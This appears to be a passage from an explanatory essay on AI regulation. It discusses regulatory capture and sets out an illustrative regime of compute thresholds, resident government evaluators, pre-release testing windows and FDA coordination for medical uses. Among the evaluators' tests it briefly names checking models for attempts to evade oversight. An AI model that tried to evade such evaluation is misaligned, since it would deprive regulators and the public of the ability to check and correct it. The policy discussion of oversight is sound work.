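Companies can also capture a regulator by keeping the rules weak. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company said it would revise the draft. Sacks's charge is a good reason to examine who writes the tests, who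 pays the evaluators and which companies are exempt, but not to reject every rule that a large company supports.

### An illustrative design

This example combines the layers in one system. It is an illustration, and its numbers are assumptions.

The regime uses training compute to decide which developers it covers. Cloud providers tell the regulator when a customer approaches the threshold of 10^26 operations, and developers with their own chips report their own training runs. A developer that crosses the threshold stays covered for three years, even if its next models are smaller. The regulator can raise or lower the threshold, and can add a developer whose smaller model performs as well as covered models on dangerous tasks.

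Covered companies must secure their weights, report on internal use every three months and give resident government evaluators the same access as employees. A named executive must sign off before a new model helps with AI research or goes on sale. The evaluators run their own tests, so a false result from the company can't mislead everyone else. A staff of 100 at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year. Five companies could share this through a compulsory levy of $10 million each, and none could choose its evaluator.

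Before the executive signs, the evaluators have 30 days to test the model for hacking, assistance with biological weapons and attempts to evade oversight. If they don't finish in time, the developer can offer the model on its own servers, because it could still withdraw the model later. Until the evaluators finish, the developer can't publish the weights or let the model do AI research unsupervised, because neither step is easy to reverse.

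Suppose the evaluators find that a model is good at hacking and poor at biology. The developer releases it but limits its strongest hacking functions to vetted customers. A law firm needs no permission to use it to summarise emails. A company that wants to sell hospitals a version that recommends drug doses must apply to the FDA, which gets the evaluators' results and tests the finished product. If a hospital later finds that the model misreads decimal points, the FDA tells the AI regulator. The regulator can then issue an order, much like an airworthiness directive, requiring the developer to fix the model and warn other users.

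If the company had built its product on a model downloaded from China, the FDA might have no evaluators' results to start from. It would have to rely on its own tests of the product, and it couldn't make the model's developer fix anything.
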